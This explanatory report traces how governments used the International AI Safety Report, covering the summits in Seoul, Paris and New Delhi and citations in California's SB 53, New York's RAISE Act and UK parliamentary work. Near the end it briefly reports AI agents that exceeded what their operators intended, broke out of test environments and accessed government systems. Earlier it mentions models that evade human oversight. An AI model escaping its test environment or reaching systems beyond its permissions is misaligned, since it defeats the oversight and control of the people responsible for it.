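# How governments have used the International AI Safety Report

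## What governments commissioned and how the report is written

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. It covers what these systems can do, the risks they pose and how developers and regulators can reduce them. About 30 governments asked for the report in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the start, and the UK government has provided most of the organizational support. An interim report came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

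### The mandate from Bletchley Park

Governments commissioned the report at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week earlier, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had proposed that a global panel of experts publish a report on the state of AI science. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) credited the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, and announced that every country present had committed to nominate experts.

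The UK government's short statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), sets out the terms. Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The report would contain no new research. It would summarise the best existing work, identify where more was needed, and be published before the next summit. Its purpose was to build a shared understanding of the risks that would keep up with the technology and help inform international and domestic policy. The statement ruled out policy or regulatory recommendations, and it did not require any country to respond to the findings or act on them. This matters for the complaint that governments ignored the report, because they had promised only to support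 its writing.

### The editions

| Edition | Published | Contributors | Who nominated the Expert Advisory Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| 2025 report | January 2025 | 96 experts | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | 18 writers, plus advisers | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
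| Second Key Update | November 2025 | 13 writers, plus advisers | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| 2026 report | February 2026 | over 100 experts | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

Each of the three main editions came out shortly before an international summit: Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The expert totals include government-nominated panel members, so they overstate how many people drafted text. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, joined the panel after the interim report. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count 29 nations in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The number fell because the United States did not back that edition.

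The two Key Updates were not part of the original plan. The team stopped taking in evidence for the 2025 report on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published the following month, OpenAI shared test results showing that a new model, o3, beat every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025) had to add a note at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*, asking readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. By October 2025, the team had concluded that one publication a year could not keep pace. The First Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities and what they meant for risks such as cyberattacks, and the Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and company risk management.

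### From draft to published text

On 1 February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for producing the report. The Chair decides the scope, with advice from the Expert Advisory Panel, and picks the writers and a separate group of senior advisers. According to the 2026 report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people then writes the chapters, and outside specialists in each subject read the early drafts. The team merges the chapters into one draft and sends it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers (leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell), and reviewers from companies and civil society organisations. The writers consider the comments and take them up "where appropriate".

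Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat collates the Panel's comments and coordinates the edits, and the Chair and secretariat try to bring members to agreement. If they fail, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, used this right in the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The report includes his view that its tone was excessively negative and might weaken its effect on policymakers, along with a complaint that the text left out human rights assessments.

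Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He invited them to submit evidence for the full report, on the grounds that they drive most advances in capabilities and also do much of the research on risk. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI joined the reviewers of the 2026 report.

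Governments nominate Panel members and comment on drafts through them. They have chosen people with very different backgrounds. The list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 includes a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and, for Japan, the chief technology officer of Sony Group. Governments can also supply money and staff, as the UK does, or host the summit at which the Chair presents the findings. Ministers from the host countries have written forewords. However, the rules leave the final wording to the Chair, and a disclaimer in every edition states that the contents do not represent the views of the governments that supported the work.

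The rules give no government a veto over the content, but officials sit on the Panel and comment on drafts, and UK civil servants coordinate the edits and advise the Chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page therefore goes too far, if taken literally, in claiming that there was no industry or government influence over the content.

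### The UK as sponsor and secretariat

The UK's role differs from other governments'. It commissioned Bengio, its science department provides operational support, and the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute (until 2025 the AI Safety Institute), the government body that tests advanced models. Staff at Mila, the Montréal AI research institute with which Bengio is affiliated, share the secretariat's work. The UK Crown owns the copyright.

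In January 2025, the UK government promised to keep providing the secretariat only "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". Its press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, said that talks under the UN's Global Digital Compact and in the network of national AI safety institutes might produce one. The arrangement had not changed a year later, when the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report published *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, which still described the report as commissioned by the UK and supported by a UK institute. The project has an international mandate but continues to depend on the UK government's willingness to staff it.

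### What the 2025 report found

The first full edition is organised around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries, and what techniques exist to reduce them. Bengio reported that capabilities had improved rapidly. A few years earlier the best language models could rarely produce a coherent paragraph, and by the end of 2024 they could write computer programs and hold long conversations. Experts' predictions for the coming months and years ranged from slow to extremely rapid progress. The edition groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses or the dependence of whole sectors on a few companies' models. Harms that were already well established included scams, sexual imagery made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations.

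Evidence was only starting to appear for other risks, including AI-enabled hacking, help with biological attacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some of the experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within a few years. On the third question, the report found that techniques for testing and restraining models existed, but none could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Developers had nothing like the quantitative safety guarantees used in other safety-critical industries. Companies also knew far more about their systems than governments or outside researchers did.

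### The evidence dilemma

The best-known passage of the 2025 report, which lawmakers later quoted, describes a problem for policymakers that Bengio called the evidence dilemma. AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, so governments will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of an advance before there is much scientific evidence about it. Early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities improve suddenly.

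The executive summary gives the reasoning behind this. Some risks emerge quickly. For example, cheating with AI in schools and universities went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting, and the more valuable preparation becomes. But while the evidence is incomplete, nobody can be sure whether the risk will emerge or whether it already has.

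Bengio pointed to two approaches that might ease the problem. One is to agree in advance that a specific finding (say, that a model can help a novice make a pathogen) will trigger a specific safeguard. The other is to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Companies have since acted on reasoning similar to the second approach. According to the Second Key Update, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons.

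In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues shortened the passage and changed one side of it. The risk of acting too early is now that governments may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions", which is somewhat more serious than wasted effort because a bad rule can be hard to remove. The risk of waiting is much the same as before.

Neither version ranks the two errors or specifies how much evidence is enough. The argument about speed favours preparing for risks that could emerge suddenly, but legislators can still quote one half of the dilemma to support regulation or the other half to support holding off. A quotation is therefore weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind.

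### What can count as use

The rule against recommendations has held through every edition. The 2024 procedures require neutrality on policy issues, and Bengio described the 2025 report as relevant to policy but "not in any way prescriptive". The interim report probably came closest to making a recommendation. Its conclusion invoked the precautionary principle to argue for an urgent effort to build consensus and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks, though it named no law or measure. Bengio keeps his own policy views separate from the report. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he argued as a researcher, not as chair, that an international agreement on AI is in countries' rational interest.

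This makes the report's influence awkward to measure. When a public inquiry issues numbered recommendations, anyone can check a few years later which ones the government carried out. Here there is nothing to carry out, and a government that reads the whole text carefully and decides to do nothing has not defied it. Use has to mean something looser, and it comes in four degrees:

1. A government republishes the report. Australia's industry department did so with the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), a web page that introduces the findings and names the Australians who contributed. This takes little commitment, particularly as Panel members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries.
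2. A government cites the report for a fact or a definition, such as the meaning of "general-purpose AI". Officials trust the text enough to borrow from it, but they might have found the same thing elsewhere.
3. A government cites the report as a reason to act, for example in the findings that open a bill or in the case a minister makes for a new programme. The report is then part of the public argument, whether or not it was part of the private one.
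4. A government changes a decision because of the report. Showing this takes some idea of what the government would have done otherwise, from an earlier draft, say, or from the account of someone who was in the room.

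## The report at the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The summits are an early test of whether governments used the report, because ministers announced beforehand how they wanted it used there. Ministers and leaders mentioned the report in their joint texts in Seoul but not in Paris or New Delhi, though the later editions were longer and better supported by evidence than the interim report.

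### Seoul, May 2024

In *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK government said the interim report would inform the AI Seoul Summit, which it was to co-host with South Korea the following week. On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), they said they intended to use assessments such as the report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The declaration's main text does not name the report. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), in which they noted the interim report and looked forward to the final version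 before the next summit, in France.

Neither group adopted a finding from the report. The ministers did describe severe risks that the report also covers, such as models that help people make biological weapons or that evade human oversight. But governments had already raised misuse and loss of control at Bletchley Park, before the interim report existed.

The annex went well beyond Bletchley, where governments had promised only to support the writing of the report. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had now all declared that they meant to use it in making policy, although the phrase "where appropriate" gave them plenty of discretion.

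### What ministers promised for Paris

The 2025 report came out on 29 January, twelve days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. In a joint foreword, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, said the report laid the foundation for "important discussions" at the summit. In a UK government press release the same day, Kyle said the report would give decision-makers the scientific evidence they needed, and Chappaz called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust".

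A promise to inform discussions is hard to check, but readers of the foreword could reasonably have expected the report to appear somewhere on the official programme. Neither minister promised that heads of state would discuss the report or that the final declaration would cite it.

The programme had taken shape well before the report was finished. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Working groups had been meeting on these themes since the summer of 2024. The week was to open with a scientific conference on 6 and 7 February and a cultural weekend. A large forum at the Grand Palais would follow on 10 February, and the leaders would meet on 11 February. More than 100 side events were planned for the last day.

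### Where the report appeared

Bengio presented the report on 6 February at the École Normale Supérieure, a Paris university. According to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, he also called for heavier international regulation and said that without government intervention he did not know "how we're going to get through this". Those were his own views, but the article's photo caption attributed the push for tighter regulation to the report. A minister who followed the presentation only through the press could have thought the report was written to campaign for regulation rather than to review the evidence.

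He discussed the science of AI safety again on 10 February, at a side event that the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, held during the forum. On 11 February he presented the report at a conference on AI evaluation, which the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) organised with Microsoft and other partners. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and one of the report's senior advisers, came closer to the leaders when she spoke at the Élysée Palace on 10 February. Her speech became *Three Fallacies* (2025). The invitation shows that the organisers were willing to hear from someone who had worked on the report, but not that the guests discussed it.

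At the Blair Institute event, Bengio shared a panel with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to London who is now at Tsinghua University. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she thanked him for the 2025 report, calling it a "very, very long" document, and said that the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and that she had not finished it. The BBC placed the panel just before the summit, but Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) and the South China Morning Post both date it to 10 February, the opening day.

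Later retellings made the remark harsher. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit Report*, published on the website of a UN programme, gives it as "TL:DR", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read". The BBC's account supports a milder interpretation, because Fu had started reading the report and was teasing the Chair to his face. She also no longer held government office, so the joke reveals little about what Chinese officials thought of the report. Her real disagreement with Bengio was over open-source AI. She considered it the safest approach because outsiders can inspect it and fix problems, while Bengio replied that criminals can use it too.

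### The complaint

People who had expected Paris to continue the work of Bletchley were angry. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused the organisers of pushing the report "quite literally" into a back room while corporate executives took centre stage. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also described the report being put in a back room, and said organisations had to use hotels around the city to present their work on security threats and companies' safety frameworks.

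In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote that the Paris summit had sidelined the report's scientists, in a hall with banners reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The forecaster Peter Wildeford complained in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the summit had moved the report to one of many side events and "ignored it completely".

These critics were not neutral, since all of them wanted a summit about risk, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Campos later informally reviewed the 2026 report. But their accounts of where the report was discussed agree with one another and fit what is known about Bengio's appearances.

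There is weaker evidence for Transformer's accusation that Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, dismissed existential risk as science fiction. China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quotes her opening remarks as a call to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI". Her words are about applications, although the banners make it easy to see why the critics took them as a dismissal.

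### The organisers' case

France had planned a different kind of summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explained that "action" meant adoption and that Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Bouverot argued that the summit's main innovation was inclusiveness. The organisers had involved more than 700 stakeholders in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. Respondents around the world had said they did not want to be passive consumers of AI and wanted a say in how developers design it and governments regulate it.

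Investment was the other priority. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion fund for Europe. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out" (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025).

This has a reasonable argument behind it. Some researchers had complained since Bletchley that talk of human extinction crowded out discussion of harms people were already suffering, such as discrimination by algorithms. A country with no advanced AI companies also has good reason to ask about access first. Participants came from more than 100 countries, far more than at Bletchley, and many had come to talk about access.

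However, this explains the summit's agenda better than its treatment of the report. The 2025 edition has sections on jobs, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and the environment, all close to the themes France had chosen. The organisers could have built a session on any of these without mentioning loss of control. AI for Good offered another explanation, that the report was "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". But the report proposes no rules, and one of its three main parts covers technical tools for reducing risk.

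The organisers also seem to have fallen short of their own plans. In the AI Action Summit press kit, they had promised to take stock of the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul and elsewhere, but according to Campos and Touzet, the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris.

### The Paris declaration and the refusals to sign

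Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the AI Action Summit declaration, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The declaration does not mention the report, which had appeared less than two weeks earlier, or adopt any of its findings. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They also reaffirmed their commitment to start a scientific panel at the UN.

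The statement's wording was probably fixed before leaders heard about the report in Paris. According to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all EU governments had voted to endorse the statement by 7:09 pm on 6 February, the day Bengio spoke at the École Normale Supérieure. Transformer, which had published a leaked draft before the summit, found the final version identical to it. But timing alone cannot explain why the statement omitted the report, because ministers in Seoul had cited an interim report that was only days old. The UK, which had commissioned the report, co-hosted the Seoul summit.

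American pressure may have played a part. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in the *Times* that the United States had demanded a statement with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If it did, it got at most one of the three. The declaration does not mention existential risk, but it covers energy and the environment and refers to the UN several times.

The United States still did not sign the statement. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Axios (2025) quoted him as saying that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. The speech shows the administration's general attitude but does not explain the refusal. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported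 only widespread speculation that the statement's language on diversity and inclusivity was part of the reason.

A British government spokesperson said that Britain had refused to sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". Wildeford, who had complained about the treatment of the report, was glad that both Britain and the United States had refused. Campos and Touzet thought the British decision could be read as a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. This reading is possible because the report covers national security questions such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the spokesperson did not cite the report, and Britain may also have preferred not to differ from the United States.

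### Was the report ignored?

The critics are right about the main stage. Bengio's known presentations of the report were at a university and at events run by other organisations, and there is no account of it featuring in the leaders' meeting. They are also right about the declaration, as its text shows.

There is little evidence about whether officials ignored the report in their own thinking. France and Britain had nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, and the French nominee, Guillaume Avrin, worked for the government's national coordination office for AI. Staff from the British, Canadian, French and Japanese AI safety institutes were in Paris and talking to researchers, according to a participant's account in the University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*. These people had every reason to know the report, but nobody has shown whether it changed their advice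 or they disregarded it. The organisers sidelined the report in Paris, but critics who said it was "ignored" claimed more than they could know.

France stated in Seoul that it intended to use the report to guide policy, and a French minister promised in the report's foreword to continue the discussion at the Paris summit. But when France hosted that summit, the report had no visible place in the leaders' discussions or their joint text. Some of the discussion did continue, but mostly among people who already cared about the subject.

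### New Delhi, February 2026

The 2026 report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 3 February, about two weeks before India's AI Impact Summit. In one of its forewords, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, looked forward to the summit, "where this Report will be showcased". In another, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that risk management frameworks around the world were "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and large gaps in the evidence, and that these gaps "must be addressed alongside innovation". He also tied safety to fair access to computing power and data, an issue that mattered more to India than to the report's British sponsors.

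Here the minister of a host country accepted one of the report's main findings under his own name, but the joint text did not include it. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not mention the report or use the words "safety" and "risk". In the passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks, and noted that understanding "potential security aspects" better remained important. The rest of the declaration covers access to AI, skills, science, energy and economic growth.

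The published list of endorsers has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. As in Paris, negotiators had settled most of the text in advance. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft that was circulated to EU governments on 10 February. That draft is almost the same as the final version, and neither mentions the report.

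The report had its own session on 20 February, the morning after the leaders gathered. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Despite the title, the panel included only one minister, Josephine Teo of Singapore. The other four speakers were all involved in producing or supporting the report: Bengio; Nelson and the moderator, Lee Tiedrich, who were senior advisers to it; and Adam Beaumont, who runs the UK AI Security Institute, which houses much of the report's secretariat.

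Teo's contribution is the most useful evidence of what a government wanted from the report. She compared Singapore to an aviation hub that builds no aircraft but still has to care how manufacturers build and maintain them. She argued that policymakers need safety research to end in "operable guardrails", such as standards or laws, and that badly targeted rules can give citizens a false sense of protection. She mentioned a law Singapore had passed the previous year, which requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone notifies them. The report covers this harm, but she did not credit the report for the law.

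She also warned that ministers in Southeast Asia could lose interest if the conversation felt too theoretical. They were interested in cybersecurity and in abusive AI-generated images, which their voters were complaining about. This may be a particular problem for the 2026 report, which dropped the 2025 report's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. The narrower scope left room for more rigorous work on a subject where evidence is scarce, but it took the report further from the agenda in New Delhi.

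Bengio saw a missing step between the science and political decisions. He defended the report's ban on recommendations, but suggested that scientists, economists and social scientists could set out reasonable policy options, including doing nothing, and the likely consequences of each. Governments would still choose among them. Nelson hoped that the evidence would produce "stronger political spines".

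### The United States and the 2026 report

The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, had by then withdrawn its support. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was the American nominee on the Panel for the 2025 report. The 2026 report lists none, though every other country remained. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. He did not treat this as a serious blow to the report, but said that broader international agreement would be better.

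The US government's absence had little practical effect, because the report never needed governments' approval. Researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other American universities helped write the 2026 report, and American companies reviewed it. The absence does more to weaken the claim that the report expresses a shared international understanding.

The United States' motive for refusing is unclear, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment. American officials may have disliked something in the drafts, which would fit Vance's hostility to talk of safety. Or the refusal may have been part of a broader retreat from international cooperation, since the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement around the same time.

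The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration little more than two weeks after the 2026 report came out, which makes the second explanation less convincing on its own. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) inferred that Washington might accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance of AI. But the report is also non-binding. It differs from the declaration most clearly in focusing almost entirely on risk, a subject the declaration avoids. This suggests that the administration objected to the report's subject or findings, though that remains a guess without a statement from it.

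## Citations in laws, parliaments and policy papers

The US federal government declined to back the 2026 report, but state legislators had already used the 2025 report more than any summit did. The fullest record of this is from California, where officials repeatedly cited the report while preparing SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable AI models. One phrase from the report passed through their documents into the statute almost unchanged.

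### The veto that came first

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training their largest models, keep the ability to shut those models down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He asked three scholars to advise him: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley.

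Newsom raised the question of evidence and set up a group to answer it four months before Bengio published the passage on the evidence dilemma. Wiener introduced his new bill on 7 January, three weeks before the 2025 report came out, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in an online archive of AI legislation.

### What the California Report borrowed

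The governor's group published its advice in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that they "build directly upon" the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which they called a "high-quality international effort to forge expert consensus". Most of their summary of what AI can do and what can go wrong comes from it.

They adopted the report's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future AI that would equal or surpass people "on all or almost all cognitive tasks". They repeated its lists of what models could already do, such as help with small programming jobs, and what they could not, such as carry out a research project lasting several days. They also used its three categories of risk and its distinction between well-established harms and harms with growing evidence, and quoted its evidence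 dilemma in full.

According to the 2025 report, some experts expected that society-wide harm could come within a few years. Bommasani and colleagues gave the timeline as "within the next few months" and cited no other source for it. This looks like a slip, but a legislator who read only the California version would have misunderstood what the experts thought.

Bommasani and colleagues also used one of the report's main findings, that the evidence has gaps, as a reason to act. They argued that, because of these gaps, the state should consider policies that produce evidence: public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. But they cited other research for the idea of evidence-generating policy, and defended it with histories of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, whose companies had hidden what they knew about the dangers of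 their products.

The group also had to update the science, because by June 2025 the companies were reporting more worrying results than the 2025 report had covered. OpenAI expected that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The group therefore relied on developers' own documents for the latest evidence on some of the risks that mattered most to legislators.

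Like Bengio, the group declined to argue for or against any particular bill. Wiener was free to turn its principles into one.

### The committee's two analyses

In California, committee staff write an analysis of a bill before members vote on it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, opens with the objection that the evidence is "still too limited to justify regulation" and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. The staff responded by quoting the International AI Safety Report's passage on the evidence dilemma, which they quoted again in the background section.

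This is the clearest example of lawmakers citing the report as a reason to act. The staff fairly quoted both halves of the passage, but they introduced it as a warning, and only the half about the danger of waiting is a reply to the critics. Further on, they wrote that Newsom had emphasized "the importance of addressing the evidence dilemma" when he vetoed SB 1047. He cannot have had Bengio's phrase in mind, because Bengio had not yet published it. The staff used the same idea to explain why the governor had rejected the last bill and to argue for the next one.

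Elsewhere they cited the report for its definition of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight. They also cited its projection that by 2030 some models would take about 10,000 times as much computing power to train as in 2023, and its material on cyberattacks and on models that evade human control. These citations have their own page references, which suggests that someone on the staff consulted the original.

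The staff credited their description of the three risk categories to the 2025 report, but it probably came from the California Report. Their sentences are nearly the same as the California Report's, including the term "foundation models" where the 2025 report uses "general-purpose AI".

The committee considered the bill again on 11 September. The second analysis, also published as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), no longer mentions the report in its opening summary. Staff carried over the background section with few changes and kept the other citations there, including the one on the evidence dilemma.

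The staff used the new summary to explain how legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which the strictest rules apply from $100 million to $500 million. In July, the staff had written that the bill contained "major provisions and recommendations" from the governor's group, but in September they wrote that it contained "some" of the recommendations. Political bargaining seems to have shaped the final terms more than anything in the report did.

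### What reached the statute

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law begins with sixteen findings in which the legislature gives its reasons. Two mention the governor's group or its report, and none mentions the International AI Safety Report.

Even so, one of the legislature's findings repeats two risk categories and three examples from Bengio's 2025 report. It expresses concern about catastrophic risks from malicious uses and malfunctions, including AI-enabled "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The categories and examples seem to have reached the legislature through the California Report, which Wiener quoted on these dangers in his July statement to the committee. The legislature left out the 2025 report's third category, systemic risks, which includes effects on jobs.

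The operative parts of the law have other origins, judging by the committee's analyses and the California Report:

| Part of SB 53 | Where it came from | Connection to the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish a safety framework | SB 1047's safety protocols; California Report | Indirect, through the argument about gaps in the evidence |
| Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | California Report | Indirect, through the same argument |
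| The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | SB 1047 | None apparent |
| Employees who report dangers have legal protection | SB 1047; California Report | None apparent |
| The state will plan a public computing cluster | SB 1047 | None apparent |
| Finding on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control | California Report | Wording originates in the 2025 report |

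One requirement more closely resembles an idea in the 2025 report. Large developers must describe how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they apply based on their tests. The report had suggested agreeing in advance which findings should trigger which safeguards. But the committee staff credited the thresholds to the governor's group. Legislators could also have taken the idea from the companies, since the legislature noted in its findings that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The Second Key Update counted at least 12 companies with frameworks.

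California's officials therefore used the report for definitions and as a public reason to act. There is no good evidence that it changed a decision. Newsom had asked for an evidence-based approach before the 2025 report existed, and many of the bill's mechanisms came from SB 1047. The committee had approved the bill by ten votes to none, so quoting the report is unlikely to have changed many minds.

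### New York and Australia

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the sponsors of a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act, also cited the report. The act requires the largest AI companies to have safety protocols for severe risks, such as models that help someone make a biological weapon. Gounardes and Bores (2025) wrote in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act* that, according to the report, AI systems might soon cause "large-scale labour market impacts", help people hack computers or carry out biological attacks, and escape human control. The British spelling of "labour" suggests that they quoted the report itself rather than the California version.

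The sponsors left out Bengio's caveats that there was little evidence for these risks and that some experts thought they were far off. They also quoted the California group's view that the opportunity for effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely", but attributed it only to "one recent report".

In New York, legislators Gounardes and Bores also cited the report as a reason to act, in a press release issued after both houses had passed the bill. They were trying to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, which she later did. They may have read the report while working on the bill, but the press release doesn't show whether they did.

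Australia's industry department has made less use of the report and has only republished it, which is the least demanding form of use. It put up a web page on the 2025 report and later one on the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, which names Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO as Australia's representative on the Expert Advisory Panel. The department last revised both pages in June 2026.

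### The United Kingdom

The UK, the report's main sponsor, has no law on frontier AI that could cite it. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models. The government had still not introduced that legislation by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

On 29 January 2025, the UK minister Peter Kyle sent a copy of the report to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. In the covering letter, Kyle (2025) promised to place copies in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. He opened it with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth and did not ask the committee to do anything with the report.

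On 3 February 2026, the day the next edition came out, Lord Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, cited its finding that capabilities were improving faster than anticipated. He asked whether the technology department should now set up a commission or working group of experts. Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates, has the exchange. He used the report as a reason to act, but as an independent peer he had to ask the government to take that action.

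The government also has its own evidence. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) reported to Parliament on the speed of AI progress, using tests by the AI Security Institute. These had found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He gave the update in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had several times gone beyond what their operators intended. Narayan knew the 2026 report, having written one of its forewords, but it was published in February, before these events. The institute's staff could tell him about them.

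Recent events also dominate the summary of *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published in November. The MPs cited agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. They listed ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of a legal right to access models. The summary does not mention the International AI Safety Report. The MPs could point to failures that had already happened, whereas committee staff in Sacramento a year earlier had needed an argument for acting before the evidence was complete.

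### What a citation can prove

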